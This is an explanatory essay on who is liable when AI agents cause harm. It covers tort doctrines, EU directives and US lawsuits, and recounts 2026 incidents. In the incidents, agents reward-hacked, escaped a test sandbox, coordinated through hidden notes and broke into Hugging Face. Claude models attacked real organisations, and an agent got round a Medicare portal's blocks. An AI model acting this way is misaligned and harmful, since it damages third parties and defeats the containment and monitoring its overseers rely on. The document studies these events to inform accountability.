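The courier could also sue the developer for selling a defective product. American courts long held manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous designs, so victims didn't have to prove fault. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, this changed with the American Law Institute's 1998 guidance, under which judges weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, a test closer to negligence.

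Under that approach, the courier would describe a safer design that was practical at the time, such as a model that stops and asks before it enters a system it has no password for. The developer might reply that the retailer gave the agent too much freedom, that an agent which keeps stopping is useless, or that software isn't a product.

A third route treats the agent like an employee. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer pays for harm that its staff cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The exception is a "frolic", when an employee goes off to do something of their own.

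Lior would apply this to AI. She argues that an AI system has no frolics, because it exists only to carry out tasks that people gave it. In her view, whoever was best able to monitor and direct the system should pay. Early in a technology's life this will often be the developer, and later the business that runs it. Where two parties share control, each should be liable for the full amount.

Her claim about frolics is rather too simple for models that learn goals their developers never chose. But the courier doesn't need that claim, because the retailer's agent broke in to get sofas delivered, which was its job.

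A more serious difficulty is that an employer normally pays only when the employee has done something legally wrong, and software can't be negligent because the law doesn't recognise it as a person. Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose a way round this in a paper for Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics. According to the law firm Jones Walker's account on Mondaq, they point out that courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. A court could likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people behind the system, without making the system a person. The court would consider, among other things, how far the system went beyond its instructions and how persistently it pursued its goal. The retailer would then be liable for an agent that broke into the courier's system if it would have been liable for an employee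 who did the same. No court has adopted this proposal as a general rule.

### Whether a careful company should pay

Strict liability is simplest for the courier, which would have to prove only that the agent caused the damage. American law already applies it to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals.

The main argument for extending strict liability to AI is that serious losses can remain even after everyone has taken the precautions the Hand test requires. Suppose every retailer has introduced the approval step and the developer has done the extra testing. If the chance of an incident is now 0.5 per cent a year at each of 20,000 businesses, there will still be about 100 incidents and $40 million in losses every year. Because everyone has been careful, the victims have nobody to claim from. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether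 negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in the use of agents can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

Under strict liability, the developer would owe the $40 million. It would take the same precautions as before, because they save more than they cost, but it would also have to raise its price by about $2,000 a year per customer. Businesses that valued the agent at less than the new price would stop using it. Negligence law doesn't force this price increase, so a careful company can sell a product that does more harm than good, as long as no affordable precaution would have made it safer.

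Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

There is also a good case for courts to hesitate. Some people benefit from AI without paying for it, so a developer can't cover its losses by charging them more. The term "AI" covers both spelling checkers and models that can break into computers, and a single rule for both would be crude. Liability might also lead publishers of free models to stop releasing them.

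The existing rule for dangerous activities shows where the two sides disagree. In the American Law Institute's version, strict liability applies if an activity creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if the activity isn't in common use. Hawthorne's question concerns the first condition. The retailer would probably avoid strict liability under the second, because booking deliveries with an AI agent is becoming common. But only a handful of companies train frontier models. A court could therefore hold a developer strictly liable if, for example, its model gave dangerous help with biological weapons, and still require the courier to prove fault.

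Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, suggest sorting AI systems by risk and by whether an accountable owner exists, much as medieval English law sorted animals. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes the result:

| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian, such as a city's advice chatbot | Fox, such as a free model that thousands of people have altered |
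| **Higher risk** | Pit bull, such as software that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf, such as a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Farrar describes the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as one version of the wolf, which is odd because the company running them was publicly known within days. The agent that attacked the courier also has an owner, so it would be a Pomeranian or a pit bull, depending on how likely it was to break into systems.

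The courier's choices under American law look like this:

| Route | What the courier must show | Who would probably pay | The best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody skipped a reasonable precaution | Whoever skipped it | The harm was unforeseeable, or the precaution cost too much |
| Defective design | A safer, practical design existed | The developer | The retailer gave the agent too much access |
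| Employer's liability | The agent was doing the defendant's work | The retailer | The rule covers people, not software |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the damage | Whoever carries on the dangerous activity | AI agents are in common use |

The victim of a break-in by an AI agent could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, but that requires proof of intent. According to an August 2026 explainer in The Indian Express, law firms say no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without a person telling it to. On 5 August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the same law against Perplexity, whose agents had entered private Amazon customer accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on an agent that nobody told to break in.

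### Where courts have placed responsibility

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the bereavement-fare case decided in February 2024, the tribunal held the airline responsible as the deployer, and nobody asked the chatbot's developer to pay. The airline had denied responsibility for its chatbot and argued that the customer, Jake Moffatt, should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. The tribunal treated the chatbot like any other page on the airline's website and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including fees, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The decision doesn't bind American courts.

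*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a vendor whose role falls between developer and deployer. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and that it discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it wasn't his employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but a vendor that does part of an employer's job may be liable for how it does that work, even if the employer made the final choice.

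A developer was the main defendant in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 the judge dismissed some of the mother's claims but allowed others, including claims about the product's design, as Jones Walker notes on Mondaq. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had heard the evidence or an appeals court had reviewed the judge's reasoning.

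In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the developer blames the user. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide. His parents took OpenAI to court in 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies causing his death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company attributing any harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him towards help more than 100 times and that he tried to get round its safeguards.

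Misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have expected it. It seems reasonable to expect that a distressed teenager might evade a safeguard, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A jury could still find the teenager or someone else partly responsible and reduce the award, as in the Tesla case. The reports don't mention a verdict.

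Many similar claims are pending. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that brings such lawsuits, filed three more in October and expects them to join the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a group of cases that a San Francisco court is handling together. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product.

OpenAI has made that argument in Florida, where victims of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing it because the accused gunman had used ChatGPT. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports the company's position that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had also asked the court to dismiss the plaintiffs' amended complaints. If the court agrees that ChatGPT isn't a product, the victims could still claim negligence but not product liability,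 which focuses on the model rather than on what individual employees knew.

None of these decisions covers the courier's situation. Moffatt, Mobley and the parents all complained about what a system told or recommended to someone, while the courier is complaining about what an agent did to a company that never used it.

### The autonomy defence in California

Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions was the best-known attempt to blame an AI system in court. California has since passed Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and bars defendants that "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

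The law does less than it is reputed to do. The Senate committee that analysed the bill found no defendant who had won with this defence. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, pointed out that it didn't make cases easier to prove. The Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety sponsored the bill, and many trade unions supported it.

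The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill that became California Civil Code section 1714.46. They worried that courts would exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The version before the committee in June 2025 didn't mention these, but the final text expressly preserves all three, so the opponents seem to have got much of what they wanted.

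In the courier's case, the retailer couldn't defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue, with much of the same evidence, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, but it would then have to discuss what it knew and which precautions it took.

### The European directives

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for consumers. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), software is a product, and the claimant doesn't have to prove fault. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as a commercial activity.

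A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The manufacturer of the whole product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component, who could be the developer of a model inside someone else's app. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, as most of the leading ones are, the victim can also claim from an importer or the developer's representative in the EU.

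When more than one company is liable, each can owe the victim the full amount. If such a rule had applied in *Benavides* and had also covered McGee, the victims could have collected the full $129 million from Tesla. Tesla would then have had to seek McGee's share from him.

The directive also eases the claimant's burden of proof. A claimant who makes a plausible case can have the court order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes the case excessively hard to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

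A company can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. The test is objective, so it isn't enough that the company's own staff missed it. If the manufacturer still controls the product after release, the defect must have been undiscoverable throughout the period of control, not just on the day of release. A developer that runs its model on its own servers and updates it would therefore have to keep up with research on how such models fail. It also can't avoid liability by arguing that an update introduced the defect after release.

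Our courier would get nothing under this directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If the agent had wiped a private customer's family photographs, she could claim for them. The directive wouldn't cover Moffatt's lost discount either, because that loss was purely financial.

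A second directive would have helped the courier more. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault, which companies can bring as well as consumers. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the system's output, which is often the hardest link to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. A European courier must now rely on national negligence or contract law, which differs between countries.

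### Actions against OpenAI since September 2026

Hugging Face could have brought the first big case about a runaway agent, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had no plans to sue OpenAI. Others have acted instead, most of them within four days.

On Monday 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction that would bind OpenAI while his June lawsuit continues. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI would have to stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he also wants to forbid the chatbot from using first-person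 language.

An injunction is much more powerful than damages because it can stop harm before it happens. Uthmeier argues that because he is enforcing a state consumer law that provides for injunctions, he needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning and doesn't have to prove that the harm would be irreparable. He also quotes Sam Altman's remarks to the United Nations about the need for caution. OpenAI responded by pointing to the training pause it had announced the previous Friday.

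The first request looks much harder to win than the ones about children, because it is a big step from deceptive marketing in Florida to control over research in California. *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a *Wall Street Journal* article published by Hindustan Times in late October, described the request but did not mention a ruling.

The *New York Times* article in The Indian Express describes the rest of that week. On Tuesday a nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's unfair competition law. On Wednesday an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, became public. The investigation concerns possible liability for harm to consumers and, according to Reuters, also covers Anthropic and other companies. On Thursday California's attorney general disclosed a subpoena to OpenAI in a wider inquiry into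 cybersecurity incidents. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in.

In October, eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI over harm to children. They accuse the company of "willful, dangerous, reckless and unlawful conduct", Hindustan Times reports.

These are demands and accusations, and a subpoena is only a legally enforceable request for information. But regulators, unlike the courier, don't have to show that they lost money themselves, and they can demand a company's internal test results before deciding whether to sue. If those results show that OpenAI knew its agents might break out, private claimants may later find negligence much easier to prove. The *Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about security when it tested its models.

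Criminal charges would be harder because prosecutors often have to prove intent. Calo warned of "victims without perpetrators". Uthmeier has called for a law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity.

### Who wants developers to pay more or less

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, David Sacks, a White House adviser and investor, and Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, are among those who now agree that AI companies are liable when their systems go rogue. Their agreement is limited, because people who hold that view can still disagree about whether a careful company should pay, and most of the money at stake depends on that question.

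Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defects in federal court. That would settle the question OpenAI has raised in the Florida State University cases. Hawley told a hearing in September 2026 that Congress needn't invent "an entirely new system". Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed roughly the opposite in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish certain details about their models. The professional would then carry more of the liability.

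Some state proposals would also reduce developers' liability. The 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have presumed developers not liable if a private body approved by the attorney general had certified their models, though claimants could have rebutted that presumption. A 2026 Illinois bill would have protected frontier developers that had published safety reports, even from claims over mass deaths, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. *Wired* reported that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it.

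The same dispute is playing out in the Tesla appeal, where each side is arguing for the position it stands to gain from. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the appeals court that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability gives companies a reason to make better and safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

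Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the court in July to overturn the verdict against Tesla or at least reduce the punitive damages, arguing in part that large awards discourage useful innovation. The attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia joined him. About three weeks earlier, his fundraising committee had accepted $25,000 from a political committee with ties to a lobbying firm that works for Tesla. The firm has many other clients, and nobody has shown that the money came from Tesla or influenced him. These details come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese article that relays Electrek's reporting. The article also describes a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems. The bill stalled in committee in March, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

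Proposals that protect a developer in return for paperwork could undo much of what the Hand test achieves. Under that test, the agent's developer should spend $5 million on testing because it would prevent $40 million in losses. Under a law like the Illinois bill, a developer could skip the tests and honestly report that it had done so. Victims of the disasters the bill covers would then bear the whole loss unless a court found that skipping the tests was reckless. A certificate is better for the public if the private body issuing it checks the tests and doesn't depend on the developers it certifies for its income.

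## When no one chose or foresaw what the system did

It is easy to blame a developer that skips an obvious safety test, but harder to assign blame when its system does something nobody asked for or expected.

Blame usually requires that a person had control over what happened and knew, or could have known, that it might happen. Both conditions go back to Aristotle. If a gale throws someone against a shop window, that person has no control. A host who serves peanuts to a guest with no way of knowing about her allergy does not meet the second condition. When an AI system causes harm and nobody behind it meets both conditions, there is a responsibility gap.

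### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave, so if it does something else, usually the maker has made a mistake or the user has ignored the instructions. With a learning machine, the maker decides only how it will learn, and its behaviour then depends on the examples it meets. It stores what it has learned in a form that people can't read like a list of rules. Matthias argued that nobody can predict or correct such a machine well enough to control it, so it would be unjust to hold the maker or the user responsible. Society could stop using these machines, or accept that nobody would be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

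The makers' lack of control is part of what the buyer pays for, because a machine that did only what they had foreseen would be of little use in unexpected situations.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and the more it decides for itself, the less they control what it does. The officer who sent it out didn't choose the target either. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape an officer's control but too young to answer for what they do. He thinks someone must be responsible for the deaths in a just war, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use these weapons.

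Critics can argue from his own conclusion. If it is wrong to deploy a weapon that nobody can answer for, then we can blame whoever deploys it for doing so.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets software with a known flaw and has to break in through it. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping hackers, to measure everything the models could do. It relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could fetch ordinary software packages from a shared internal service.

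Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 were not solved by any model in its own tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 per cent can't be solved in the intended way. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also let some agents work for much longer than its products allow. A persistent agent with an impossible task has an obvious reason to look for another way to pass.

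OpenAI had plenty of warning. On 8 May, during training, an agent that couldn't open the documents it needed tried to reach the internet through the package service. Within days, agents were using the service to leave one another notes asking for missing files. By 26 May some had gone online without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed. In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

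The service broke down on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. Staff discovered the takeover the next day, made repairs and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the agents' messages in early July or understand what they meant. The company accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes warnings that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on".

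OpenAI's training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and received a reward, which made it more likely to do something similar again. OpenAI later discovered that this sort of cheating had become more common over the training runs that produced the research model.

The scale of what followed was new. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, along with some internal data.

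The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they assumed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scoring. METR understands that OpenAI had never included that check, so the agents could have handed in the answers without the attack.

In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. These notes are good evidence of a fault in the model, but much weaker evidence that it deserves blame. A person who left such notes would have no excuse, but as with the Replit agent's explanations, nobody has shown that these agents had anything at stake in whether others accepted their reasons.

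METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much text to review that they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, read most of it. They warn that they can't rule out deception in its analysis. They also didn't examine the training or most of the earlier warnings, and OpenAI has given the only detailed account of those.

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

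Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had broken into OpenAI's systems, and on 20 July they connected this with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the connection on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

The company shut the research model down and removed the package service from the testing environment. It tightened the isolation of its tests and began to monitor agents' reasoning throughout the training and testing of its most advanced models. If staff receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are now supposed to pause the activity. (The longer pauses in training came on top of this.)

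OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had long used this kind of monitoring, but mostly on agents that wrote code for its staff, not on research, so it only had to use an existing precaution more widely. This is probably the most damaging fact in its report, although the claim that monitoring would have worked is OpenAI's own and depends on hindsight.

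How much OpenAI could have foreseen depends on how generally one describes the harm, as Lior argues about negligence. Nobody could have predicted the act itself, in which hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about a check that didn't exist. By 5 July, and arguably from late May, OpenAI had good reason to expect this kind of act, in which agents escape from a test and misuse other people's systems. Its researchers had known for a decade about the general risk that a model will cheat when cheating earns a reward.

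OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But OpenAI had made the model persistent on purpose, and the test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Only the messages were unplanned, and some OpenAI staff had seen those in May.

### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, the first in April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

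Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and that their task was to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, the internet connection was open. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that it had reached a real company and continued the attack.
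- Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal test model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That is mostly persuasive, though less so for Opus 4.7, because a model that attacks what it finds in a hacking exercise is doing what it was told. Either way, anyone could have foreseen that a hacking model with an open connection might hack something real. Nobody at either company knew the connection was open, but Anthropic accepts that checking it beforehand or watching the logs would have helped reveal the problem.

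In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine on 18 June (19 June in Australia) when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information. The agent found a way in. "There were blocks which were clearly coming back", the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent saw health statistics and internal file names but, according to OpenAI, no patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

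OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach annoyed the government more. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. The company waited until 10 September to email the agency responsible, and it used an address for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it.

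OpenAI had less reason to expect a break-in from an agent looking up statistics than from one practising hacking. But agents in OpenAI's training had been getting round blocked resources since May, and one of the company's teams had seen some of this about three weeks before the break-in.

| Case | Was the exact act foreseeable? | Was the kind of act? | Was the general risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | Yes, by 5 July at the latest | Yes |
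| Anthropic's tests | No | Yes, if anyone had checked the connection | Yes |
| Medicare portal | No | Arguably, after what OpenAI's staff saw in May | Yes |

### Finding someone responsible anyway

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone. We still blame him, because he was in control when he decided to drink before driving, and he knew the risk. Many replies to Matthias trace responsibility back in the same way, from the harm to an earlier choice. For the attack on Hugging Face, which no one at OpenAI chose, one such choice was OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July without wider monitoring.

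This reply works well when a kind of behaviour has occurred before and the developer knows or should know about it. It covers a first occurrence only if the general risk was already serious enough to require the missing precaution. The risk in Anthropic's tests probably was, since checking whether a hacking exercise has a live internet connection takes little effort.

A review set up after the Medicare breach proposes putting this idea into criminal law. A company would commit a "failure to prevent" offence if its model engaged in harmful activity that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which cites the BBC. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone intended the particular act. Britain has had a similar offence since 2011 for companies whose staff pay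 bribes. The Australian government has accepted the review's recommendations, though Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* says only that the government will consider changing the criminal law.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander has control over an autonomous weapon even though she can't choose each target, because whether it harms anyone depends on her order. Human soldiers also make their own choices, but their commander still bears some responsibility for what they do. On this view OpenAI had control, because its staff started the tests and could have stopped them, as they considered doing on 27 June. But control is only one of the two conditions for responsibility. A commander who had no reason to expect a massacre still has an excuse, so Himmelreich's argument isn't enough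 on its own to establish responsibility when something happens for the first time.

Trystan Goetze (2022) thinks that computing professionals should take vicarious responsibility, meaning responsibility for what someone or something else has done, even when they are not at fault, because their work ties them closely to the systems they build. Similarly, parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window apologise and pay for the glass, even if they were watching the child as carefully as anyone could. This kind of responsibility applies even the first time a kind of harm occurs, but it doesn't identify anyone to blame.

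Maximilian Kiener (2022) suggests that people can close the gap by choosing to make themselves answerable for the harm, which means they owe the victims an explanation and a proper response. They can do this before a system goes into use or after it has caused harm, so his proposal also covers the first time a harm occurs. He rejects an earlier proposal that a commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever her weapons do.

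Anthropic came fairly close to accepting full responsibility when it wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". But it was promising to repair its own procedures, and a company that expects a bigger scandal may not volunteer to take responsibility. A regulator could make that commitment a condition of running dangerous tests.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, because people can hold one another responsible by demanding reasons or criticising the values behind a project, as well as by blaming someone for a result. This is true, but someone who defines the gap as a situation in which no one deserves blame will say that it still exists.

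Peter Königs (2022) is more cautious. He wants those who believe in a responsibility gap to explain exactly when it occurs and why it would matter. We accept that some harm is nobody's fault. If lightning burns down a house, the owner needs insurance more than someone to blame. That comparison is less reassuring when a company built the system that caused the harm and expects to sell it.

| Reply | First occurrence | Repetition |
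|---|---|---|
| Blame for an earlier choice | Only if the general risk already required the missing precaution | Yes |
| Himmelreich | Shows control, but not knowledge | Yes |
| Goetze | Yes, without blame | Yes |
| Kiener | Yes, if someone agrees to answer | Yes |
| Tigard | Yes, in forms other than blame for the result | Yes |
| Königs | Doubts that a gap would matter much | Little reason to think there is a gap |

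### Four gaps and the wish to punish

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) think that philosophers have argued too much about blame and have neglected other things that can go missing. They distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved can't explain the system's behaviour to those it affected.
- **Public accountability:** officials can't explain to citizens what a system did on the public's behalf or to public services.
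- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or run a system don't know what they are supposed to do to prevent harm, or aren't able to do it.

Closing one of these gaps may leave the others open. In the Medicare case, a court could in theory find OpenAI careless, but Australians would still have gone three months without anyone being able to tell them about the breach. The clearest problem at OpenAI on 27 June was a lack of active responsibility. The staff on call had a warning but apparently no firm rule about when to stop a test, and the people who knew about the agents' messages weren't in charge of responding. OpenAI's new plan is meant to fix this by spelling out who may pause what.

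People may still want someone to suffer for a harm, even if the machine isn't a fit target for punishment and no person deserves it. John Danaher (2016) calls this a "retribution gap". He worries that the public will turn on a scapegoat or lose respect for the law, although he adds that people who dislike retribution might see the gap as an opportunity. Lima and colleagues' finding that people want to punish machines supports part of his argument. The on-call staff who let the test continue would make convenient scapegoats, much like the safety driver in Tempe.

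### Making the AI system a legal person

Some lawyers would deal with such cases by letting victims sue the AI system itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them liable for any damage they caused. There is a precedent in companies, which already own property, sign contracts and pay damages. If an AI system had its own insurance or fund, victims could collect damages without a long argument about which of several businesses was at fault.

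More than 150 experts signed an open letter against legal personhood for AI systems in 2018. Joanna Bryson and two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, had already explained the main danger in 2017: owners could use it to avoid liability. If a developer registered an agent as a legal person, gave it $1 million, and the agent caused $50 million of damage, the victims could take the $1 million, but the developer would keep everything the agent had already earned for it. Air Canada tried to get a similar result by calling its chatbot a separate legal entity.

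The law could require the agent to carry $50 million of insurance to protect victims, but it could just as well require the developer to buy that insurance. Legal personhood for the agent would add very little except a new party to sue, and that party can't feel shame or go to prison.

The European Parliament changed its mind in 2020 and said that AI systems should not have legal personhood. Idaho and Utah have ruled it out by law. The case for personhood would be stronger if AI systems one day had interests of their own, but those interests would be a reason to give them rights, not to transfer their owners' liabilities to them.

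### What is left of the gap

Suppose a developer isolates its tests properly, monitors its agents and studies every incident that other companies report. One of its models then causes harm in a new way that none of these precautions catches. The developer chose to run the model and knew in a general way that something could go wrong, but that knowledge isn't enough for blame, since an airline knows the same about every flight. Unless it was wrong to run the model at all, nobody deserves blame for the harm. The developer can still explain what happened, apologise and pay compensation.

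None of the incidents of 2026 is a clear example. The closest is the scale of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. In early July, a careful person at OpenAI might have expected a few agents to get online and try a leaked password, but probably not hundreds dividing up the work. OpenAI's blame for its weak precautions may therefore not extend to everything the agents did, even though better isolation could have prevented all of it.

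If the first company to see a new kind of behaviour tells the others, that behaviour should not surprise the industry again. Anthropic found its own breaches because OpenAI had published an account of similar ones, and by then the earliest was three months old. In Australia, companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, according to Computertrends. The government plans to legislate such a duty in 2027.

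Other developers also need to know the cause. The Decoder describes METR's proposal that independent researchers investigate whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address its causes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Without one, a competitor that reads about an incident can't tell whether its own models share the fault. If the first company never discloses the incident, a competitor whose model later does the same thing can truthfully say it had no warning.

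## When no single company could have prevented the harm

A company may be unable to prevent a harm by itself, even if it has had every warning. Dozens of other companies may contribute to the harm, or a stranger may cause it with a model that the company published years earlier. A rival may be about to release something just as dangerous. The possible loss may also be so large that the company has little reason to guard against most of it. People can usually find someone to blame, but doing so may do little to prevent the next harm.

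### Agents with different owners

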